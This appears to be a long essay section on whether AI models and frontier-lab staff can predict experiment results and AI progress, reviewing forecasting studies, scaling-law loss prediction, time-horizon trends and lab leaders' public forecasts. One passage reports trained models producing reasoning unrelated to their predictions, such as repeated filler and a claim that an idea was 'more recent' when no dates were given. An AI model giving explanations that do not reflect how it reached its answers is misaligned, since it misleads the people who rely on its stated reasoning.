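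In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to find better reasoning. They built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and trained small models with 8 billion parameters. For 170 of the pairs, they could extract an explanation from the paper that had compared the two methods. A model trained on these explanations did much worse than one trained on the outcomes. The table shows both teams' results.

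| What the team trained the model on | Wen and colleagues (GPT-4.1) | Mule and colleagues (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| Outcomes only | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Written reasoning | 48.0% | 37.5% |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning on outcomes | Not tried | 71.4% |

Both teams counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order of the ideas, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Qwen3-8B started at roughly that score. GPT-5, a far larger model, scored 61.1% on Mule and colleagues' pairs without special training.

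Explanations from papers should be better than GPT-4.1's, but 170 may be too few to learn from. Mule and colleagues also trained a model on GPT-5's arguments about 1,369 pairs, keeping only those that reached the right answer, and it scored about 25%. Accuracy recovered only when they rewarded the models for correct predictions and left the written reasoning unconstrained.

Some of that reasoning had little to do with the predictions. One model, trained by reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning, stopped writing reasons partway through its training. When the team penalised short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences and then gave its prediction. Another wrote that an idea was better because it was "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates. A third wrote coherent arguments and was right 71% of the time, but these may not describe how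 it reached its answers, just as Polanyi's formula may not describe how cyclists steer.

A model can learn to predict results from outcomes alone, but nobody can yet say what it has learned. In Collins's terms, the knowledge is explicit by mechanization, because anyone with a copy of the model can use it, but not by elaboration, which would require someone to write it down as advice. Wen and colleagues looked for simple rules that might explain their model's success. They had a language model propose features that the winning ideas might share, such as a new design or more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. For 255, the trained model was still right at least 62% of the time on pairs where the feature pointed to the wrong idea. The model slightly favoured complicated and specialised ideas, and the team can't rule out that it uses some other shortcut. It may have learned thousands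 of regularities that are each too weak to be worth writing down.

The model learned from the results of thousands of published comparisons, which no single person had studied in full. The evidence doesn't show that it captured the researchers' tacit knowledge, because the researchers did no better than chance on the pairs they judged. A forecaster can treat the model's predictions like unexplained hunches from someone with a good track record.

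That track record has limits. Mule and colleagues' test ideas came from the same years as their training ideas, so their 77.1% partly reflects filling in gaps in a known period. On newer ideas from outside NLP, such as methods for synthesising speech, the same model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 unpublished ideas, which had each taken researchers about 100 hours to carry out. It was right 63.6% of the time, and random guessing would do that well about one time in twelve. Published comparisons also leave out the ideas that researchers quietly abandoned, which are the ones a lab would most like to be warned about.

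### A lab's own records

Frontier labs keep records of their own experiments, which are a better source of outcomes than conference papers. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and several universities, tested how much such records help a model predict results. They gathered records of 2,653 experiments from nine settings. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each setting had a standard recipe for training or running a small model, and each record described a change to the recipe and the result. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read some of the records and predicted the results of changes it hadn't seen.

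Wang and colleagues scored the predictions mainly by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the experiments, from best to worst, with the real order. If there are n experiments and dᵢ is the gap between the predicted and actual rank of experiment i, then, provided there are no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of dᵢ²) / (n(n² − 1))

A score of 1 means that the predicted order was exactly right, 0 means that the two orders were unrelated, and −1 means that the prediction was backwards. Suppose someone ranks five experiments correctly, except that they swap the best with the second best and the worst with the second worst. Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 0.8.

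The model's average rank correlation across five settings rose from 0.506 without any records to 0.774 with records from the same setting. Wang and colleagues also tried five settings in which the model saw records only from the other four, and the average rose from 0.628 to 0.729. In two of those five, the improvement could have been due to chance.

Better ranking led to better choices. When the model picked three of sixteen experiments, having records from the same setting cut the gap between its best pick and the best experiment available by an average of 58%. Ranking all sixteen cost about $6, while running a typical experiment cost about $127.

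In the one setting where Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, having records affected scores more than the choice of model. The worst model with records scored 0.64, slightly higher than the best model without them, which scored 0.62. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for much longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records raised its score to 0.89 even with little reasoning.

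This suggests that much of what lets an experienced employee predict the next result could be relational tacit knowledge. It may be in the logs, and a newcomer could use it if given those logs, including the ones from failed experiments, and a model to read them. An outsider with an equally good model but no logs would make much worse predictions, however much they knew about AI in general.

### When records mislead

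Records from elsewhere can also make predictions worse. One of Wang and colleagues' settings used a version of Nanochat, a small open-source project for training chatbots. Its standard recipe already included Muon, an optimizer (a method for updating a model's numbers during training), and the proposed change was a variant of Muon.

A simple statistical method looked up the most similar changes in the other settings and took the median of their results. Most of those changes had helped, so the method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a version of the loss. But the change made the model worse by 0.036, about six times the usual variation between repeated runs of the same recipe. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that the change would make the model worse by 0.035.

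The old records were accurate but described a different change. Switching to an optimizer like Muon may well help a model that doesn't use it, but that doesn't show that changing the version of Muon would help a recipe that already works. Across all five settings, the lookup method did worse with records from other settings than Claude Opus 5 did with no records.

An engineer who changes jobs can make the same mistake by expecting a change that worked at their last company to work at the new one. The result depended on what the last company was already doing, and the engineer may never have known all of that, so their prediction may leave out a necessary condition.

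### How large will the effect be?

A correct ranking shows which experiment to run first, but not how much the winner will improve the model. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were unreliable at predicting scores, so the team, mostly at Meta, had them choose between candidates instead.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes to programs for eight small tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or telling dog breeds apart. They asked for half of the changes to improve the program and half to make it worse. Five newer models then read the code and each proposed change, and predicted the program's new score.

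Across the 269 changes with usable results, the predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half the variance in the actual effects (R² = 0.49). R² here is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual effects, so it would be 1 if they lay on a straight line and 0 if they were uncorrelated. The weakest model's R² was 0.13. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to make the dog-breed program worse, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that it would, but the change made the program considerably better.

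Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change had an actual effect of 1 unit, Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted about 0.61 on average. But any imperfect forecaster will seem to underestimate the biggest results in hindsight, because some of those results were partly luck. Someone planning experiments has only the prediction to go on. In the same data, when Opus 5.5 predicted an effect of 1 unit, the actual effect averaged about 0.8, so for planning purposes its predictions slightly overstated the effects.

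Repeating a training run with different random numbers gives a different score, so even a perfect forecaster would make some errors. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they couldn't estimate how large those errors would be. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated this for another set of 1,173 experiments by repeating 24 of them nine times each. On its scale, predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608, while a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between the two.

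### Knowing which results are predictable

Experts may know which results they can predict, even if they can't predict most of them. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and gave them to AI models and to specialists in each subject. The specialists were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. These scores are lower than those for pairs of ideas partly because most questions asked for a number or a written answer, which is harder to guess.

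The specialists and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. But they did better on the questions that the specialists had rated as predictable, so the specialists' ratings would have helped someone decide which of the models' answers to trust. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

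Kahneman, by contrast, felt sure of predictions about officer candidates that turned out to be worthless. One difference may be that the scientists rated the question as well as their own answer. A specialist may know facts about the experiment itself, such as that a reaction follows from well-understood chemistry or that nobody has tried anything like it.

This gives forecasters a better way to question experts, which is to ask both what will happen and whether anybody could know without trying it. They should expect the answer to the second question to be "no" much of the time. If the specialists were right 80% of the time when they gave the highest rating and only 20% of the time overall, they can't have given that rating to more than about a quarter of the questions. An AI researcher with equally good self-knowledge might decline to answer most questions about 2030, and journalists would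 then probably quote someone who did answer.

### What about the labs' own staff?

There seems to be no published test of how well staff at frontier labs predict the results of experiments. Wen and colleagues don't show that any of their 25 researchers worked at one, and Bansal and colleagues had no human forecasters. Lab staff might do much better than Wen and colleagues' researchers, because they would be judging changes to a system they work on every day and have access to the kind of records that helped Claude Opus 5 so much. But they may also tend to make the same kinds of mistakes as each other.

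The closest test is the main part of Jaffe and Sherburn's study. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and gave them eight research problems, such as choosing the data for training a small model. An expert decided which experiments to run and an AI agent wrote the code, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. AI models then took the expert's place under the same rules. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37.

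Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask the experts to predict anything, and some of the experts' skill had little to do with prediction. In the strongest human attempts they reviewed, people used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Someone who works this way can be wrong about most ideas and still make progress, because they find out quickly and with few resources. Success at research is therefore weak evidence that a person can foresee results.

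Predicting results may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result, and decided in advance when to abandon a run. It seemed to need less compute to reach a given score, though the difference could have been due to chance. It also read more papers, so its predictions may not have caused the difference.

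A lab could test its staff by asking them to write down a prediction before each experiment. About 200 predictions are needed to tell someone who is right 60% of the time from someone tossing a coin. A team that runs several small experiments a day would have enough within a few months.

Findings about small experiments might not hold for large ones, though. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and a typical experiment in Wang and colleagues' collection took about 42 hours on one chip. Improvements often shrink as models grow, and a researcher sees very few results from a frontier lab's biggest runs.

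### From next week's experiment to 2030

Even a perfect record of ranking next week's experiments would leave out much of what is needed to forecast AI a year or two ahead. This limits the test used in the four-way table of stated and unstated knowledge, where a researcher's hunch counted as useful for such a forecast if past hunches had been right often enough.

A ranking of ideas contains no information about the overall rate of progress. If all of a lab's ideas next year were half as good as this year's, its researchers could rank them just as accurately, but progress would halve. A car insurer can forecast the number of accidents next year quite well without knowing which drivers will crash. Similarly, someone forecasting AI in 2030 may learn more from a lab's average yearly gain than from the person who is best at picking its experiments.

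Good judgement also can't improve on the best idea available. Foster and colleagues had an AI agent propose 15 candidates at each step of a research problem, and a second model chose which one to run. Helped by small pilot experiments, this raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.729, where 1 is the best published result. The guided agent also took only about 15 hours to reach the score that the unguided agent reached in 24. To find the limit of better choices, the team ran all the candidates and let the agent continue with the one that turned out best, without counting the extra time. The score rose only to 0.759. Even with perfect choices at each step, the agent fell well short of the best published results because it could choose only among its own ideas. People at a frontier lab may have better ideas, but a forecaster would need to know both how good those ideas are and how well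 the staff choose among them.

The settings will also change. Records from other settings helped Claude Opus 5 less than records from the same setting, even though those other settings all used small models of a similar type. By 2030 labs will probably have changed their standard recipes many times, and nobody has records from those future recipes. A researcher whose intuition comes from today's recipes may make the same mistake as the method that recommended more Muon.

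Forecasters can still make use of skill at choosing experiments by measuring it. If AI models become better at it, they may speed up AI research, and a forecaster can include that speed-up without asking researchers for predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with the AI Futures Model, a set of equations for estimating when AI will reach various levels. They had found that the computing advantage of the best AI models over their experts was doubling every three months. When they put a similar rate into the equations, measured against general ability instead of time, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

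They call this a naive extrapolation, and it depends heavily on what is measured. In the same experiments, the quality of the models' final results doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear sign of acceleration. The earlier date also holds only if the trend continues and skill on a frontier lab's clusters grows at the same rate as skill on a single chip. Models would also have to improve at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments, which the experiments didn't test because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied all the problems.

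The researchers' review of the models' work gives one reason to expect a slowdown. Among 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, they found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the problems or the 40-hour limit. But faster progress may eventually require new inventions, and these experiments include no example of a model or a person producing one.

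## How forecasts by lab staff have fared

Lab staff also forecast things much larger than a single experiment, from the results of a training run that will finish in a few months to the year in which AI will outdo people at nearly everything. Their short-term forecasts have been much more accurate than their long-term ones, partly because the short-term forecasts use measurements that only the lab has.

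### The loss of the next run

A lab can't afford to repeat a very large training run until it goes well, so it wants to know beforehand how the run should turn out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI trained much smaller models in the same way, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

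L(C) = aC^b + c

This has the same form as Microsoft AI's formula for comparing designs. C is the compute, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove.

OpenAI didn't publish its values for a, b and c, so this example uses the invented values a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. A lab trains three small models, with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and wants to predict the loss of a run with a million units.

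| Compute | Loss | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | |
| 10 | 2.589 | 0.411 |
| 100 | 2.262 | 0.327 |
| 1,000 | 2.002 | 0.260 |
| 10,000 | 1.796 | 0.206 |
| 100,000 | 1.632 | 0.164 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.502 | 0.130 |

The lab has measured only the first three rows. The second fall is about 79% as large as the first, and under this kind of law each later fall shrinks by the same proportion, so the lab can predict a loss of 1.50. Someone who expected each tenfold increase to bring the same fall of 0.327 would predict 0.95, which is lower than any amount of compute could achieve.

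A small error in one model's loss can cause a much larger error in the forecast. If poor settings had raised the third model's loss from 2.262 to 2.272, the same calculation would give 1.58 instead of 1.50. The lab therefore has to train every small model equally well, and then train the big one well enough to reach the loss on the curve. OpenAI writes that scaling laws hold for "properly-trained" models, and training a model properly takes a lot of unwritten know-how.

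OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without looking at any results from it, and the prediction was very close. Outsiders knew the general formula, which researchers had published years earlier, but they didn't have the fitted numbers or the amount of compute, so they couldn't have made the same forecast. This is the kind of relational knowledge most useful to a forecaster, because it predicts well and the lab could write it on one line.

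### From loss to abilities

Knowing that a model's loss will be 1.50 doesn't tell anyone whether it will be able to write a working program. OpenAI tried to predict that too, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI found that, roughly,

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are positive numbers that it fitted to small models. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a small model solves every problem 5% of the time. The left side is then −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. If k is 0.2, a thousand times as much compute multiplies this by 1000^(−0.2), or about 0.25, which gives 0.75. The pass rate is then e^(−0.75), or about 47%.

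OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the one group OpenAI shows results for and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extend. It can predict that a model will get more reliable at something small models occasionally do, but not when a model will first do something small models never do. This is a serious limit because forecasters usually care more about those first successes.

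A trend in test scores can also reverse. The hindsight neglect task checks whether a model can tell that a bet was sensible even though it lost, or foolish even though it won. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so a forecast that extended the trend would have been wrong.

Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models give to wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong answer 3%, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model might give them 20% and 30%. The larger model gives the right answer four times the probability, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a lab would also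 have to forecast how probability shifts among the wrong answers.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that nobody truly knows what models are capable of "until they're deployed to a million people" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He later forecast that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was "three to six months" away, and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

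He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was talking about jobs in general, so most listeners would have thought he meant code written by programmers everywhere. On that reading he was wrong. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic at about 20% to 40%.

The forecast did better at Anthropic, though how much better depends on what counts as code. Seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams were near 90%, and the company as a whole might have been too, counting scripts that people run once and throw away. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic.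 When Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, Amodei said he meant "many teams".

Fortune called the forecast largely true of Anthropic, partly because Claude had written nearly all of one new product. It also reported Amodei's time frame as six to nine months, which made the forecast look more accurate than it was. In May 2026, fourteen months after the speech, Anthropic put Claude's share of new code at more than 80%. This suggests Amodei's forecast was too early by most of a year, even for his own company.

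One miss of this size is only modest evidence that somebody forecasts badly. Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to mean that he gave about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so about 35% to what happened. A sceptic who had given 80% to what happened would score better than him by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, where one bit means having given the outcome twice the probability.

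Amodei knew things about the next version of Claude that outsiders didn't. But he could infer little from this about how quickly banks or hospitals would change the way they write software, which may be why he did worse on the wider reading of his forecast. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two", but that he might not have predicted the direction code took. An error of a year or two is large in a forecast that looks two to four years ahead, as several of his do.

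### An intern by September

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a livestream that the company might have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as saying "We think it is plausible". A reporter at The Information took a firmer forecast from remarks by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on the same livestream, and wrote that OpenAI "expects" to have these systems. The company has since called the intern a goal. Missing the date would have proved an expectation wrong, but not a claim that something was plausible.

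On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building a research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning.

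The claim is believable, since human interns need help too, and it has some outside support. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. But a program can check the answers to these tasks, and models did much worse on Epoch's tests of real office work.

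The intern forecast is still weak evidence that OpenAI's staff can predict the future of AI. OpenAI was predicting its own product, and it had eleven months and a large budget to make the prediction come true. It also measured the result itself, and the forecast would have failed under a stricter definition, such as a system that could do an intern's whole job without help.

### The biggest claims

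Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues collected several longer-range predictions by lab leaders in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some predictions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Deadline | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | It is "increasingly likely" that AI will surpass any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Missed, on an ordinary reading |
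| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | A year left |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI will "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Two years left |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Something one could "sort of reasonably call AGI" | Five to ten years, possibly nearer five | Nearly four years left at the earliest |

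All four men run companies that train frontier models, but their dates range from 2025 to 2035. Some of this spread arises because they define the milestone differently. The rest suggests that seeing a lab's private results isn't enough to settle when AI will reach the milestone.

### What other forecasters expected

Murphy and colleagues gathered these claims to compare them with forecasts from a panel of 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has surveyed the panel regularly since mid-2025, with prizes for accuracy. On average, the panel put only 23% on a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. Panellists were predicting how the panel itself would describe the world in 2030, so the figure isn't quite the probability of that scenario. The institute revised its report after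 critics pointed out the difference.

The panel nearly allows a comparison between lab staff and everyone else. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in the AI industry, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. People in the industry therefore forecast much like the other experts and not much like the heads of their companies. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff at top labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered, so those with the most inside knowledge may not have taken part.

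Nobody seems to have published a scored comparison between lab staff and other forecasters, but outside forecasters of AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) to forecast four AI milestones. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

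The newer panel made a similar mistake about mathematics. Its median member gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest open questions in mathematics, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Events with a 20% chance do happen, but this one happened more than four years before the panel's deadline. On mathematics, Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027 looks better than the panel's.

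Forecasts by individuals outside the labs have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) named ten tasks and gave AI either an 80% or a 20% chance of being able to do each by the end of the year. By August, AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics and roughly on schedule in organising events and making videos. Overall, it was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, even though several respected colleagues of the newsletter's writer had said in January that the predictions were probably too optimistic about AI progress.

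### Drawing a line through public data

A forecaster without inside information can extend a public trend. In AI the best-known trend is the time horizon, which METR's researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them involving software, and had AI models try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

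H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, 20 months later. That month METR reported a horizon as long as 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated that the current doubling time was 3.6 months. Someone who had noticed the faster growth of recent models and assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted 32 hours. Extrapolation therefore worked well only for people who based it on that recent growth.

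The expert panel seems to have extrapolated from the wrong period of past progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, on how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Doubling every seven months would give 3.4 hours, and doubling every four months about 6.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

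Time horizons measure only part of what people want to forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how heavily commentators rely on them. The tasks measured are in software engineering, but people often post the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Amodei's forecast about code was wrong for a similar reason, because companies don't use models for everything the models can do.

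### Where an insider's advantage could come from

Anthropic's staff could use Mythos before METR published its result, so they could have beaten the panel on that question just by reporting what they had seen. Such advantages don't last long. In Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a well-connected outside researcher guesses that a lab's private information is worth about as much as seeing all the public news and rumours from 2.5 months in the future. The median answer from lab staff the researcher asked was similar, though nobody has done a proper survey.

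If time horizons double every 3.6 months, lab staff who see models 2.5 months before the public does are seeing horizons about 1.6 times as long as those publicly known. That is a large advantage in a forecast for next quarter, but a small one in a forecast for the end of 2030, about 49 months away, because it shortens the forecast period by only 5%.

Insiders also know their company's plans, which should make them better at forecasting what happens at their own lab than what happens elsewhere. The little evidence available fits this. OpenAI met its goal for a research intern, and Amodei was more accurate about Anthropic's code than about code written elsewhere. But it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from knowing the plans and how much from having the power to carry them out. Managers can choose what to build, when to release it and how to define success. Engineers who use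 Claude wherever possible, partly to test it, also raise the share of the company's code that Claude writes.

The remaining possibility is that years of work on these models give lab staff an intuition about where AI is heading that they can't put into words. If so, they should forecast better than outsiders who have seen the same results. No published study has tested this, and the researchers outside the labs who guessed which of two ideas would outperform the other did no better than chance.

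Lab staff may also misjudge the present. Anthropic surveyed its employees about their use of its models and cited the answers in a risk report in February 2026. METR (2026) thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions poorly. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much the tools help.

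### Believers, colleagues and investors

Lab leaders have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, because it attracts investors, customers and staff. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that AI was moving fast and that his earlier prediction had come true. He may still have been sincere. He told the think tank that he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would be as capable as Nobel Prize winners within two to four years, and that if progress stopped, people would "spend the next ten years laughing at me". An incentive can also bias people who aren't lying, for example by making a generous definition of "the code" seem natural to them.

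Selection may matter more, because people who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to join a frontier lab and to talk about it in public. A rough comparison by the research group AI Impacts some years ago found that surveys put human-level AI about a decade later than voluntary public statements did. Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. Epoch AI reports that most participants in a survey forecasting AI progress in 2025 had some experience in the field. Half of the participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for a less demanding milestone, assuming it happens this century.

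Surveys of AI researchers in general don't provide a stable alternative. Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would be able to outperform people at every task. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

Selection also makes a correct prediction less impressive. Suppose that in 2019 a hundred of a thousand AI researchers believed, for no good reason, that larger models would keep improving, and those hundred went on to join or found labs. When larger models did keep improving, the labs would be full of people who had been right, but only because they had all made the same lucky guess. Agreement among colleagues also adds little evidence, as with the two excited insiders who had seen the same experiment.

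The 2022 tournament also asked specialists about other technologies, which can help show whether they were simply optimistic. Specialists expected faster progress in AI than superforecasters did, and were less wrong. They also expected faster progress in green technology, but there they were more wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect rapid progress, and AI happened to progress rapidly.

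### Whether to defer

One argument for deferring to insiders is that some of them got the most important forecast right. Around 2020, Amodei and his future co-founders measured how models improved when they cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and predicted that the improvement would continue at $100 million and beyond. By his account, many people inside and outside OpenAI disagreed. His group staked a company on the prediction, which proved correct. Outside forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, even when offered prizes for accuracy. On mathematics, adding a year or two to the lab leaders' dates would have given a better forecast than the expert panel's median. Insiders may overestimate the speed of progress, but this is a smaller fault if everyone else underestimates it.

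But outsiders could have made the same forecast. Kaplan, McCandlish and others published the scaling laws in January 2020, while still at OpenAI, and anybody could have extended the curves. The founders differed from most readers mainly in believing them. METR now publishes time horizons, and anyone who extends the recent trend gets most of what an insider could offer, without the insider's financial interest in the answer. Deferring to insiders also requires choosing which ones, and Musk's and Hassabis's forecasts were as much as ten years apart. The 2022 tournament helps little with that choice, because participants' accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with their views on risks over the rest of the century.

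The reply seems stronger for forecasts more than about a year ahead, where a ten-week lead matters little. For the next few months, an insider who describes a particular unreleased result deserves a good deal of trust, much more than one who only names a year. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to record predictions of many abilities before its large training runs, and hoped that other companies would do the same. Labs could earn more trust by publishing those predictions once each model was out, so that outsiders could see which abilities lab staff can foresee, and how far ahead.
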